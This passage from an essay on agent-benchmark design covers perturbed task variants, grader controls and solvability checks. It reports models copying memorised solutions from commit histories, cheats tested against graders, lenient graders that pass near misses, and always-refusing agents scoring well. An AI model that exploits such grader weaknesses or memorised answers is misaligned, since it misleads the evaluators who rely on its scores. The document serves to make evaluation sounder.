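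No model scored above 22% on either of these two types. They belong to a category in which the 21 models lost about 41 points on average, the largest loss in the benchmark. Without these two types, the average loss is about 31 points.

The other four types in that category add a preference to the user's message, such as "Use the cheapest available tool if possible". The original tool remains correct if the descriptions show that it is cheaper. These variants can fairly test whether a model reads descriptions, but the clean task never asked for a cheap tool, so the drop in performance includes the effect of a new requirement. Adding the preference to the clean task too, and the rival tool only to the variant, would fix this.

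The fault types have a similar problem. The harness intercepts the model's first call, returns an error message instead of a result, and passes the model only if it makes the correct call again on its next turn. That makes sense after a timeout. But one of the errors is for invalid or expired credentials, and repeating the call with the same credentials would be pointless. Another is for exceeding a per-minute limit, and the model has no way to wait.

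On these two doubtful types, o4-mini scored 9.5% and 7.0%, compared with 52% to 67% on the other four. Zhou and colleagues describe the differences between error types as small relative to the differences between models, but this is not true of o4-mini. Its average loss is about 28 points across all six types and about 10 without those two.

The six types that add tools mostly keep the task fixed, but the builder has to check what the new tools would do. The researchers told a language model to propose tools with different purposes, and for a question about the type of a gene mutation, it added `mutation_type.annotate` next to the correct `mutation_type.find`. An annotation tool might still report the mutation type, and the builder can't run this one to check because nobody implemented it.

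### Four targets and three types in AgentPerturb

AgentPerturb, published in October 2026, is the most systematic attempt to cover these kinds of change in one design. Xu and colleagues perturb four sources of information: the user's request, the procedures for doing the task, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the tool contract, meaning the tools' names, arguments and descriptions. In each source they remove something, add something redundant or make something incorrect. Each of the twelve resulting families contains one variant of every task, for a total of 300 variants per benchmark. A language model writes the edits, and a separate model accepts or rejects them.

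Relative losses varied widely between models. On the professional tasks, from a benchmark called APEX-Agents, the average loss was 21.8%, but Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%. On the everyday software tasks, from Toolathlon, the average was 26.4%, and losses ranged from 11.6% for Claude Opus 5 to 55.6% for GLM-5.2.

The Toolathlon percentages are fragile because GLM-5.2 solved only four of the 25 clean tasks. Those 25 are also not a random sample of the benchmark's 79, because the researchers kept only the tasks for which they could finish every run within their computing budget.

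Using the five models with complete results for each family, Xu and colleagues also found that the losses on APEX-Agents were spread over many families, with changes to procedures doing the most harm. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change.

A reader can't tell from the three labels what an edit must preserve. To illustrate the twelve families, Xu and colleagues describe an "incorrect" request in which the target branch of a software repository changes from `main` to `release`. But they instruct their checking model to reject any edit that makes a different answer correct. A user who names `release` wants the work on `release`. If the grader still requires it on `main`, an agent that follows the request fails, and the agent can't discover the mistake unless another source names the right branch.

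They also forbid the model that writes the edits from changing a value. It may misspell a name or change its capitalization, but the name must still refer to the same thing. Under that rule, the model could misspell `main` as "mian" but could not replace it with `release`.

The coding task appears to be only an illustration, so it doesn't prove that invalid variants affected the results, but it does show that "incorrect" can cover both a typing error and a different task. The same list includes a procedure that changes from "test before merge" to "merge before test". If merging first is the team's actual policy, an agent that does so has done nothing wrong.

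APEX-Agents tasks come without any earlier conversation, so for the context family the generating model writes one that fits the request and then damages it. Comparing the two runs isolates the effect of the damage only if the clean run includes the undamaged conversation. Otherwise the runs differ in both the added conversation and the damage, and a lower score could come from the extra text alone.

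### When the agent needs what the edit removed

Removing a necessary fact changes what a good agent should do, so the builder has to decide where the fact can still be found and set the success criterion accordingly. If the fact is in a file or database that the agent can read, the agent should search for it. If only the user knows it, the agent should ask, and the test needs a simulated user who can answer. In both cases, the original final state remains the right criterion. If nobody can supply the fact, the agent should decline and say what is missing, and the grader should check for that explanation and for an unchanged database.

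Instructions about the output need the same care. The required answer format is one of the facts that Xu and colleagues let their generator drop from a request. An agent can't infer that format from the data, so a program that parses the answer may mark a correct answer wrong.

Xu and colleagues attach a note to the task, called a recovery annotation, which states that the agent must ask for the missing fact. In the valuation case described earlier, the correct calculation is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6, where 17.1 is the multiple that the edit removed, 4.5 is a second multiple and 466 is the target company's earnings in millions of dollars. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0.

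The missing multiple still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could read. An agent that found it there could have answered correctly without asking anyone. That agent would fail a literal requirement to ask, so the criterion should accept the correct answer whether the agent asked for the multiple or found it in the deck.

Whether the agent could ask the user questions matters most for missing user information on Toolathlon, the family with the largest loss. Xu and colleagues describe a simulated user as part of their general method. They specify the agent software, time limits and graders for their experiments, but do not establish that a simulated user was available in the Toolathlon runs. Their checking model may accept a variant because the agent could recover the missing fact by asking the user. Without a simulated user in the run, that variant would pass the check but be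 impossible to solve.

This family is one twelfth of the variants. Even if every variant in it were impossible, the correction formula would put the average success rate on the rest at 18.4 ÷ (11/12), or about 20.1%. Against a clean rate of 25.0%, the relative loss would be about 20% instead of 26.4%. So missing users could not explain most of the Toolathlon result, but they could explain the finding that this family is the worst.

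Some evidence suggests that many agents would have failed anyway, because an agent that doesn't notice a gap won't ask about it, even when someone is there to answer. Xu and colleagues read the traces of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a variant after solving the clean task. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In only one did it state a problem clearly, and it then gave up without asking the user.

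Twenty of those runs came from Toolathlon, where 20 failures in 300 variants account for the model's whole loss. The ten from APEX-Agents account for at most about 3 of the 41 points the model lost there, probably because the grader gives partial credit and the audit covered only outright failures. The traces also come from one model and mix all the families, so they can't show whether the missing-information variants were solvable.

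Rerunning that family with a simulated user and recording whether each agent asked, searched or guessed would settle the question. In any case, builders should report the family's results separately. A drop on these variants measures how often agents notice that something is missing, and averaging it with the effect of typing errors hides both effects.

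## Automatic checks on the edit and on the grader

Once a builder has written down the invariants, a program can check many of them on every variant with almost no effort. It can compare the variant with its clean copy, load the changed files, and run the grader on outcomes already known to be right or wrong. Only a person or a language model can decide whether a new sentence changes what the customer wants, but the program leaves them fewer variants to read.

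### Faults in the base task

A variant inherits the faults of its base task, and widely used benchmarks have many. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its change solves the problem. Three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024, yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it re-examined.

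OpenAI chose the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the report never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other faults. One task's report asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a new function called `get_annotation`. The report doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

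OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not re-examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved more reliably. Most tests that accept wrong fixes would be among those tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews disagreed most about tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete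 fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Such faults are easy to overlook because they produce passes, and people usually investigate failures.

A base task that no agent can pass counts as a failure in both its clean and perturbed versions. If 16% of base tasks are like this, a drop of 10 percentage points on the sound tasks appears as 8.4 points. The relative loss stays the same, because both success rates shrink by the same factor. Overly strict tests can distort the results more, because they can make a harmless rewording look like a loss of robustness. For example, an agent may pass the clean task only because it happens to choose the function name that the tests import. After the rewording, it may choose another name and fail with an equally good fix.

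Memorised solutions can also create a false drop in scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included when the project had introduced it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A perturbation that renames a function or rewords a report may remove the cue for a memorised solution, and the score then falls only because the agent has lost an unfair advantage.

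Most builders can't afford five engineers per task, but they can run the grader controls described below on every clean task before making variants. They should also check that the starting state is stable. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a checking agent rebuilds each environment twice and compares snapshots of the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email. If two clean builds differ, the tester can't attribute a difference between a clean task and its variant to the perturbation. *STAGE-Claw* combines this check with three others into a score out of 100 and accepts tasks above 80, so a task could fail one check and still get in. Builders should reject a variant if it fails even one invariant check.

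### Comparing the variant with its clean copy

The basic check on an edit compares everything the agent and the grader use before and after the edit: the request, the tool list, the database, the budget and the grader's files. Only the part the builder declared as changed may differ. Suppose the declared change to the refund task is one extra lamp order from May. If the builder adds it through the shop's ordering function, that function may also reduce the stock of lamps and update the customer's most recent order. Comparing the two databases reveals all three changes, and the builder can decide whether the unplanned ones matter.

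The program should then load the changed data through the code that the agent's tools use. A date in the wrong format can make `get_order` fail for every agent, even if the file looks fine to a person.

When the edit inserts a sentence, the program can check that the original request still appears word for word and that the insertion doesn't contain the answer. A paraphrase would always fail the word-for-word check, so the program can instead compare the names, numbers and dates in the two versions. That comparison would have caught the patient called "Jonh" in AgentRobustBench, but it would miss a change from "refund" to "exchange".

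### The automated checks in RSE-Bench

RSE-Bench, the benchmark presented in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* in October 2026, has a detailed set of such rules. It tests agents that write down lessons from completed tasks and reuse them later, to see whether ordinary clutter teaches them bad lessons. The builders took tasks from six existing benchmarks, which cover spreadsheets, scanned documents, a simulated household and sequences of related jobs. They made four noisy versions:

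- Instruction noise adds text to the request.
- Evidence noise adds material to the files, pages or observations that the agent reads.
- Record noise deletes about a quarter of the characters in the log from which the agent learns.
- Binding noise attaches the result of one attempt to the log of another.

Agents that learned under noise improved only 25.5% to 42.1% as much as they did with clean learning, depending on the type of noise. When the noise appeared only in the final test, scores fell by an average of 3.6% for instruction noise and 6.3% for evidence noise. Losses this small are easy to produce by accident. If 6.3% of the evidence-noise variants were impossible to solve, that could explain the whole effect.

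Record and binding noise act after the grader has scored the run, so they can't make a task unsolvable. A program can verify them completely by confirming that only the selected characters are missing, that the scores are unchanged, and that the swapped results are exact copies of the originals. Checking instruction and evidence noise also requires judging meaning, so a language model reviews the variants that pass the program's checks, and people audit a sample.

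The program first strips the noise from every noisy task and requires the rest to match the clean task, including its identifier, question, target answer and grader. It also rejects any release that rewrites a grading file. The table lists the main additional rules. The faults in its last column are illustrations, not cases the builders reported.

| Rule | What it prevents | What could still pass |
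|---|---|---|
| The original question appears word for word | A rewritten request | An added "Store credit is fine too" |
| The insertion contains a full sentence | An empty perturbation | A sentence that distracts nobody |
| The insertion does not contain the answer | A copied answer | "Forty euros" when the answer is "40" |
| The insertion matches no banned pattern | A new output language, unit or file name | The same demand in unexpected words |
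| The insertion does not ask for material to be copied out with the answer | Extra text in the graded output | Another request that alters the output |
| The original files or pages are intact | Lost or altered evidence | An added record that answers the question equally well |
| The question does not count or list everything in a file that gained material | A worksheet count that the new sheet makes wrong | "Find the latest date in the workbook" |
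| The simulated household has the same commands and rewards | A changed simulation | Repeated text that fills the agent's context |

For scanned documents, the answer check matches whole words, because a simple search for a short answer such as "4" would reject any insertion that contains "14". The program skips the check for tasks where the grader runs or inspects the agent's work, because those tasks have no answer string to search for.

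Spreadsheet tasks are among those it skips. An agent with no learned lessons solved 79.6% of the clean spreadsheet tasks and 83.8% of those with instruction noise. The gain is about three tasks out of 80 and may be chance, but hints in the added text would also raise the score. For these tasks, only the model's review and the human audit could catch such hints.

For scanned documents, a model first marks the areas of the page that contain the evidence. A program then draws a short extra record, such as a figure from the previous year, in a blank space nearby. It repeats the drawing on an untouched copy and rejects the variant if any pixel outside the new record has changed or if the record overlaps the marked evidence. The pixel comparison is exact, but the checks protect the evidence only if the model marked the right area.

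For spreadsheets, the program adds one worksheet at the end and requires the original sheets to stay identical byte for byte. For a CSV file, a plain table of values, it adds a final column. The answer can still change even if the original data doesn't, because a task might ask for the total of every numeric column. The rule about counting and listing addresses one form of this problem, and the model has to find the rest.

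Tasks that use the same page or workbook share the added material, and if one question is rejected, the whole group is withdrawn. A builder who perturbs one shop database for many tasks needs the same rule, because an added record can be harmless for one task and not for another. For example, a lamp order from May doesn't affect the refund task, but it changes the answer to a task that asks how many lamps the shop has sold.

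### Checking exposure

RSE-Bench separately checks whether the noise reaches the agent's learning component, because an agent that learns only from its scores never reads the damaged log. It records every request that the learning component sends to its model. To check record and binding noise, it replays the same learning step with and without the noise, keeping the stored lessons and task order the same. Scripted replies replace the model's answers so that randomness can't cause a difference. RSE-Bench then compares the two sets of requests one by one and counts the noise as exposed only if the prompt changed while the system message and other settings stayed the same.

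The researchers also measured how often the noise appeared in the learning inputs of two methods, ACE and RethinkSkill, on spreadsheet tasks. For ACE, which keeps a list of tips, instruction and record noise appeared in 100% of inputs and evidence noise in 97%. Binding noise altered only 32 of 150 inputs for ACE and 22 of 150 for RethinkSkill, because the random delays often left results in their original order. It also caused the smallest average loss for these two methods, possibly because it altered so few of their inputs.

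The researchers' figure of 100% exposure to record noise for RethinkSkill looks doubtful, because they describe the method as learning from scores and the grader's explanations, which record noise leaves intact. The figure may count damaged logs instead of changed requests.

The paired replay does not cover evidence noise. For the household tasks, the program requires one recorded run in which the added text appeared after the first step, but the tested agent may take a different path and never see it. For the refund task, it is enough to search the messages sent to the model for the inserted text, as Shahriyar and colleagues do, or for the error message if the perturbation is a fault. A match shows only that the model received the text, which it may have ignored.

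### How a sound edit breaks the grader

The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) separates the validity of a task from the validity of its grading. The rules above mostly protect the task. RSE-Bench's builders copy each grader unchanged, which prevents tampering, but the same grader can score runs incorrectly once the environment has changed. This error produces no warning, because a benchmark's grader always returns a verdict, valid or not, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out.

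An edit to a test can make its state check fail correct agents, which increases the measured drop. Suppose the check searches for the lamp's refund under the number 501. If the builder adds an older refund to the database, the shop's software may number the lamp's refund 502, and every agent fails. A check that requires 12 rows in the orders table fails when the variant starts with 13, and a check that compares the exact refund time fails after a deliberate delay. If the builder adds records to the agent's database but not to the expected one, the two differ before the agent has done anything.

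Some graders require certain actions, either in addition to a final state or instead of one. A grader might require a call to `get_order` even though the reworded request now supplies the order number, item and card. An agent that goes straight to `refund_item` then makes the right refund but fails. The same problem occurs when a tool is renamed and the grader still requires a call under the old name.

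A retry after a timeout can make a grader too lenient. If the state check only verifies that 40 euros were refunded for the lamp to the right card, it passes an agent that issued the refund twice. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of environments based on Indian workflows, has a separate rule against extra actions such as a double refund.

Computing the expected state separately for each variant removes many of these faults. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays the reference solution from the agent's starting state and compares the result with the agent's final state. The expected state then automatically reflects the variant's row counts and added records. But it will be wrong if the variant makes the reference solution wrong. For example, if the task is to book the cheapest flight and a variant adds a cheaper one, the replay still books the old one.

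The replay also needs its own copy of the environment. If it runs in the database the agent just used, it can pay the lamp's refund a second time. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) sets out properties that any grader should have. The grader must not alter the state it examines, must give the same verdict if run again, and must not let the order in which runs are scored affect the results. If it crashes, it should restore the state and report the crash.

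A program can test whether a grader's verdicts are repeatable and unaffected by order by grading the same runs twice and in a different order. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, regraded all 1,210 submissions, and every verdict stayed the same.

### Four controls

A grader can be consistent and still be wrong, so the builder also needs to run it on outcomes whose correct verdicts are known. Four kinds of run serve as controls:

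- The reference solution should pass.
- An agent that does nothing should fail.
- A near miss, which does almost everything right, should fail.
- A different correct route should pass.

In the version of the timed-out refund where `get_order` lists refunds, the reference solution looks up the order, makes the refund, receives the error, looks up the order again, sees the refund and stops. Suppose the expected database wrongly contains two refunds because it was produced by a script that retried the refund, and the grader compares the whole database, including a log of lookups. The table shows the verdicts before and after two repairs.

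| Run | Correct verdict | Original grader | After recreating the expected database from the reference solution | After also ignoring the lookup log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Do nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Near miss: retry and pay twice | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Different route: one refund, with an extra lookup first | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

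The original grader is wrong on three of the four runs, and the do-nothing run does not reveal the problem. Recreating the expected database corrects two of those verdicts. The agent that took the different route still fails because its extra lookup added a log line unrelated to the refund.

One near miss is rarely enough. The refund has four invariants, so the builder should also try refunding the kettle, refunding the wrong amount, refunding to another card, and making the right refund while cancelling an order. Running the same controls on the clean task shows which errors the perturbation introduced. A pass for the reference solution shows that the grader accepts the right result, but not that an agent could find the steps, since they are already written into the script.

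Existing graders often fail these controls. *Veritas* (2026) ran all four on the graders of existing benchmark tasks. The grader was right every time on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near miss, and it caught 53% of a task's near misses on average. No grader rejected a different correct route.

On another 24 tasks, all about airlines, the reference solution doesn't change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the state check. Of these, 23 had no other check, and the do-nothing run received full marks. Such tasks hide brittleness, because an agent that gives up after an error message still passes, and the pair adds nothing to the measured drop.

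Careless agents are a harder test of a grader than idle ones. Navital Gym aims to keep agents that read nothing from solving more than 25% of tasks, but on its public set of tax tasks, a scripted agent that read everything and made two slips scored 80%. One of its idle agents always refuses, which is a useful control when a benchmark contains deliberately unsolvable variants. If refusing is correct on most of them, an agent can score well without examining anything.

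Builders can generate near misses automatically. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, cut recordings of people completing tasks just before the last required step, and the grader wrongly accepted 6 of the 182 shortened recordings. *Veritas* shortened reference scripts or deleted lines from them. Of the altered scripts that the graders accepted, 15 on Terminal-Bench and 18 on a related scientific benchmark had the same effect as the full script, so they were not misses. A builder should therefore confirm that a near miss leaves a different final state before blaming the grader.

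Testing the grader with a different correct route matters most when the grader compares text. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 16 of 150 audited failures were grader errors. In five of these, string matching had rejected correct answers in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. If the task requires a particular method, however, the grader should reject a route that avoids it, even when the final result looks the same.

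### Graders that match text or use a language model

When a task ends in a written answer, a program has to decide whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) introduces AgentProp-Bench, which alters one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester in a weather query. The paper compares two kinds of grader with human verdicts on 100 of the resulting answers.

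They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own pass rate but judged at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The string matcher passed an answer if it contained any word of more than three letters from the reference answer, or if the reference's first 20 characters appeared near its start. Its κ against the human verdicts was 0.049. A majority vote of three language models matched the human on 75 of 100 answers, when chance would give 56, so its κ was (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.43. The vote was too strict, passing 25 answers when the human passed 38.

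Such errors can shrink the drop that a perturbation test reports. If a grader passes a fraction a of correct runs and a fraction b of incorrect ones, an agent with a true success rate s has a reported rate of b + (a − b)s. If a and b are the same for clean tasks and variants, the reported drop is (a − b) times the real one. The three models passed 19 of the 38 correct answers and 6 of the 62 incorrect ones, so a is 50% and b is about 10%. With these values, a real drop of 20 points would be reported as about 8.

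The assumption that a and b stay the same did not hold for the string matcher. It overstated success on the perturbed runs by 34 points, enough to reverse the comparison with the clean runs. An incorrect answer about Manchester's weather can share many words with the correct answer about London's, so the matcher passed answers that the perturbation had made wrong.

The human verdicts cover only perturbed runs, so they don't show whether the three models grade clean runs as strictly. Most of the verdicts come from one of the researchers. A second person judged seven of the answers and agreed on six. With 100 answers, the 95% interval for the models' κ runs from 0.24 to 0.62. A builder who uses a model as grader should collect human verdicts on both clean and perturbed runs, because any difference in the grader's strictness between them changes the measured drop.

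Agreement between two graders does not guarantee that their grade is correct. In *Back to Basics*, a person reviewed 30 runs that a model and a programmed grader had both marked as failures, and found that both were wrong about three of them.

### Auditing a grader with blinded cases

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited their grader more thoroughly. They built 3,000 tasks from 500 existing programs, many of them scientific. An agent sees examples of a program's inputs and outputs and writes its own version. The grader, which they call a verifier, then compares the two programs' outputs on hidden inputs. It has to accept harmless differences in format or rounding and reject real errors.

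The researchers first adjusted the verifier's tolerances using 35,873 constructed outputs, some correct and some deliberately altered. The adjusted verifier judged every output correctly, but that proves little because they had used the same outputs to adjust it.

They then froze the verifier and tested it on 1,200 new cases made from 100 tasks. It accepted 3 of 800 incorrect outputs and rejected 6 of 400 correct ones, an overall error rate below 1%. All six were three-dimensional shapes whose surfaces had been divided differently. Only 24 of the correct outputs were three-dimensional shapes, so the verifier rejected a quarter of them.

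Two people then judged a blinded set of 200 cases, with one output labeled correct and one labeled incorrect from each task. They agreed on 96% of the cases, and after adjudication, 2% of the original labels were found to be wrong. Measured against the final labels, the verifier accepted 2 of 100 incorrect outputs and rejected 2 of 100 correct ones.

With a at 98% and b at 2%, a real drop of 20 points would be measured as 19.2 points. Errors of this size hardly affect a perturbation test if they are equally common on clean tasks and variants. But two errors in 100 cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.6% to 7%. The cases also used constructed outputs, and agents may make other kinds of mistakes.

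False accepts matter more when agents rarely succeed. Seven of the eight models that Li and colleagues compared passed only two to six tasks on a subset of 100. A false-accept rate of 2% could produce about two passes, though the real number of false passes is probably lower because many failed runs never produced a working program.

The researchers also tried three simple cheats that return one of the published example outputs. None of the cheats passed any of the 3,000 tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they had admitted a task only if all three cheats failed on it, so this result was guaranteed. Similarly, once a builder has repaired or discarded every variant that fails the four controls, the remaining variants are guaranteed to pass them. To estimate how often the grader is still wrong, the builder has to freeze it and have someone write new correct and incorrect outcomes for both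 the clean tasks and the variants.

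## Showing that the changed task can still be solved

A grader can pass all four controls on a task that no agent can complete, so the builder also needs a witness, which is a script, model or person that completes the variant. The witness should work with the tested agent's tools, information and budget.

### One success and many failures

If the grader was right to accept it, a single success shows that the variant is solvable, even if every other attempt fails. It doesn't show that the variant is valid, because an agent can pass the ambiguous refund request by guessing that it refers to the lamp.

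A tester learns much less about solvability from failures than from a success. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a variant has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. After 20 straight failures, the tester can be fairly confident only that this agent's success rate is below about 14%, and another agent might do much better.

An agent's published score sets a minimum on the share of variants that can be solved. If an agent averages 62% over several runs of the same variants, it must have solved at least 62% of them at least once. Wang and colleagues ran each AgentNoiseBench task four times. When tools returned incomplete responses, o3's score on the in-store tasks fell only from 64% to 62%, so most of those tasks were probably still solvable, even though GPT-4.1 fell from 59% to 13% under the same kind of noise.

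Solvability is harder to judge for delivery tasks with failing tools. GPT-5.2 had the best score, 28.7%, compared with 62.1% on the clean tasks. So at least 28.7% of the variants were solvable, but the average scores don't show whether the rest were. Results for each task could raise that minimum, because different models may have solved different variants.

Builders have five kinds of witness to choose from. They differ in cost and in what their success leaves open.

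| Witness | Main cost | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, replayed unchanged | Seconds of computing | Whether an agent could find the steps and values in the script |
| Reference solution, adapted to the variant | An engineer's time for each kind of change | The same, unless the script obtains every value as an agent would |
| Paths listed from a graph of the tools | A description of every tool's inputs and outputs, written in advance | Whether the request tells the agent what it needs |
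| Model given hints | One or more model runs | Whether the hints supplied a fact that the agent lacks |
| Person | Skilled time for every variant | Whether the path fits the agent's tools, knowledge and limits |

### Two errors of plain replay

Replaying the reference solution takes little compute, but it can fail on a solvable variant and pass on an impossible one. Suppose `refund_item` needs an order number, an item and a card. The reference solution calls `get_order` for the customer, then `refund_item` for the lamp in order 1042, with the arguments to both calls written out.

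When the builder renames `refund_item` to `issue_refund`, the script still calls the old name and gets an error, so the check reports that a solvable task is impossible.

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) cites studies that found recorded website test scripts break mostly because a page's structure or the labels that identify its buttons have changed, not because a function has disappeared. So for interface changes, most replay failures are probably false alarms. A builder who discards every variant that fails replay will remove many of the changes that the test was meant to include.

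The builder can fix this by making the same change to the script. One rule that replaces `refund_item` with `issue_refund` works for every task that uses the tool. If the variant removes a tool and leaves a substitute, someone has to write the new steps.

In another variant, `get_order` stops returning order numbers. The request doesn't include the order number, and the simulated customer doesn't know it. The script still passes because it doesn't use the result of its lookup. It sends the hard-coded order number 1042 to `refund_item`, and the database ends in the expected state. An agent could do the same only by guessing the number.

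A passing script is therefore good evidence of solvability only if every value it gives to a tool comes from the agent's instructions, the request or an earlier tool result in the same run. A program can check this by looking for each call's arguments in the messages before it. In the broken variant, 1042 doesn't appear in any earlier message, so the program flags the call.

This search wrongly flags values that a script computes, such as the sum of two prices or a date worked out from "tomorrow", because they appear nowhere in the messages. Someone has to inspect those cases. The search also doesn't show whether an agent would choose the right value from several visible ones. For example, `get_order` returns both the lamp and the kettle, so a script that refunds either one passes the search.

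### Paths known before the wording

A benchmark builder can avoid searching for a solution by designing the solutions first. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built the ToolMaze benchmark this way in *When Tools Fail*, starting with 270 tools modelled on real services. A language model assembles some of them into a task graph, in which each node is a tool call and each arrow carries one call's output to the next. A program checks that the graph has no loops, and a second model checks that the data passed along each arrow make sense.

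The builders then group tools, or short sequences of tools, that do the same job. A program uses these groups to list all the valid routes through the graph. A model writes the user's request only after the program has listed the routes.

ToolMaze has tasks at four levels of complexity. The simplest is a single chain of calls, and the others add interchangeable tools, interchangeable sequences, or several of these in one graph. It also has four types of fault, because a tool can return either an error or wrong data in the correct format, and the fault can be temporary or permanent. ToolMaze places each fault at a chosen tool, so its builders can check which routes still work.

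A permanent fault in a single chain leaves no route to the original outcome. Zhu and colleagues intend the single chain to test whether agents handle failure gracefully as well as whether they can execute the task, so these variants need a different grader. They account for two of the 16 combinations of complexity and fault. If a tester spread tasks evenly over the combinations and graded them all by the original outcome, one variant in eight would be impossible to pass. An agent that solves 60% of the others would then score 7.5 points lower because of the impossible ones.

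Zhu and colleagues describe their set of recovery paths as "provably complete", but the proof covers only the graph and assumes that the tools treated as interchangeable really are. Two currency converters may accept the same inputs but use different exchange rates, so the grader may accept only one result.

The wording of the request can also omit information that is in the graph. One of their task specifications asks for Apple's share price in euros. If the model that writes the request leaves out the currency, every listed route still exists, but the agent has no reason to convert the price.

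In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) list paths in a similar way for 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. They define 56 types of information, such as a person's name or a purchase's status, and describe each tool by the types it needs and the types it returns. A task specifies which types the customer provides and which they want. A program computes every sequence of tools that leads from the provided types to the wanted ones and discards the task if there is none. Liu and colleagues also discard tasks that an agent can solve in fewer than five distinct calls.

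The perturbation blocks tools that lie on the valid paths. The program chooses these tools before the run and always leaves at least one complete path. When the agent searches for a blocked tool, it gets a replacement that returns an error, silently returns a wrong value, or does a related but different job. Every model faces the same blocked tools.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with no tools blocked. Its score fell to around 30% when only one path remained and to 11.4% when that path was the longest. Because at least one path is guaranteed to remain, this test measures weak planning much better than one that removes tools at random.

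An agent still has to discover the path. Agents in PlanBench-XL find tools by describing what they need, and each search returns at most 30 tools. If the search never returns a necessary tool, the agent cannot complete the path, so Liu and colleagues tested the search separately.

Whether an agent can recover from a silent fault also depends on whether it has reason to suspect one. In one of their examples, a tool returns "tuna" as the status of a refund, which a careful agent would question. If it returned "refunded" instead, an agent might reasonably believe it. A path to the solution would still exist, but the agent would have no reason to look for it.

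Listing paths takes a lot of work at the start, because the builder has to describe every tool in the same terms. It suits new benchmarks better than existing ones, where the requests are already written and nobody has recorded which tools can replace each other.

### Faults with a way to recover

Benchmark builders can also start with working tools, introduce known faults and make sure that each fault has a remedy. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this in ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks. It defines five kinds of fault, each with an intended way to recover.

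| Fault | Intended recovery | Best accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|
| The tool no longer matches its documentation | Work out from the results how the tool now behaves | 51.8% |
| A correct call loses or changes its arguments on the way to the tool | Check the required inputs and rebuild the call | 35.3% |
| The tool times out or crashes | Retry a limited number of times, or use another tool | 45.7% |
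| The result arrives in a different format | Extract the value and convert it | 75.0% |
| Sources disagree or are incomplete | Check that each source is complete and reconcile them | 46.0% |

The last column gives the minimum share of solvable variants for each fault, assuming the grader made no false accepts. For lost or changed arguments, that minimum is just over one third. The evidence that the remaining variants can be solved comes mainly from reviewers, who checked every variant for a valid recovery path and revised or removed those without one.

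When models failed a task, Tian and colleagues also gave them targeted hints about recovery, and the models then solved many of the failed tasks. This is good evidence that those tasks had a solution, although a hint can contain a fact that the agent could not have discovered alone. It doesn't show whether the tasks that failed even with a hint can be solved.

Conflicting sources need the most care. Tian and colleagues define the correct answer as the one the undamaged tools give, and they state that agents should not choose it by majority vote. Suppose two stock-checking tools report 12 and 15 lamps, and 12 is correct. A script that calls the right tool and uses its answer will pass. An agent can pass reliably only if something, such as a date or an incomplete record, shows that the other tool is wrong. Reviewers will notice that this evidence is missing only if they read the messages the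 agent sees without knowing which tool the builder damaged.

Wang and colleagues took a different approach in AgentNoiseBench, where a language model writes the noise for tasks from existing benchmarks. They look for a prompt θ that does as much damage as possible to a reference agent, o3, without making the task impossible:

maximise L(A, G(x; θ)) subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1.

Here x is the clean task, G is the model that writes the noisy version, L is the reference agent A's performance loss, and S equals 1 if the noisy task is solvable.

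As with the attacks on text classifiers, the search favours invalid variants, so the constraint alone must exclude them. But in describing the method, Wang and colleagues don't explain how they determine S. After the search, they freeze the prompt and use it to generate the noise for every tested model. A prompt that met the constraint on some tasks during the search could still make another task impossible.

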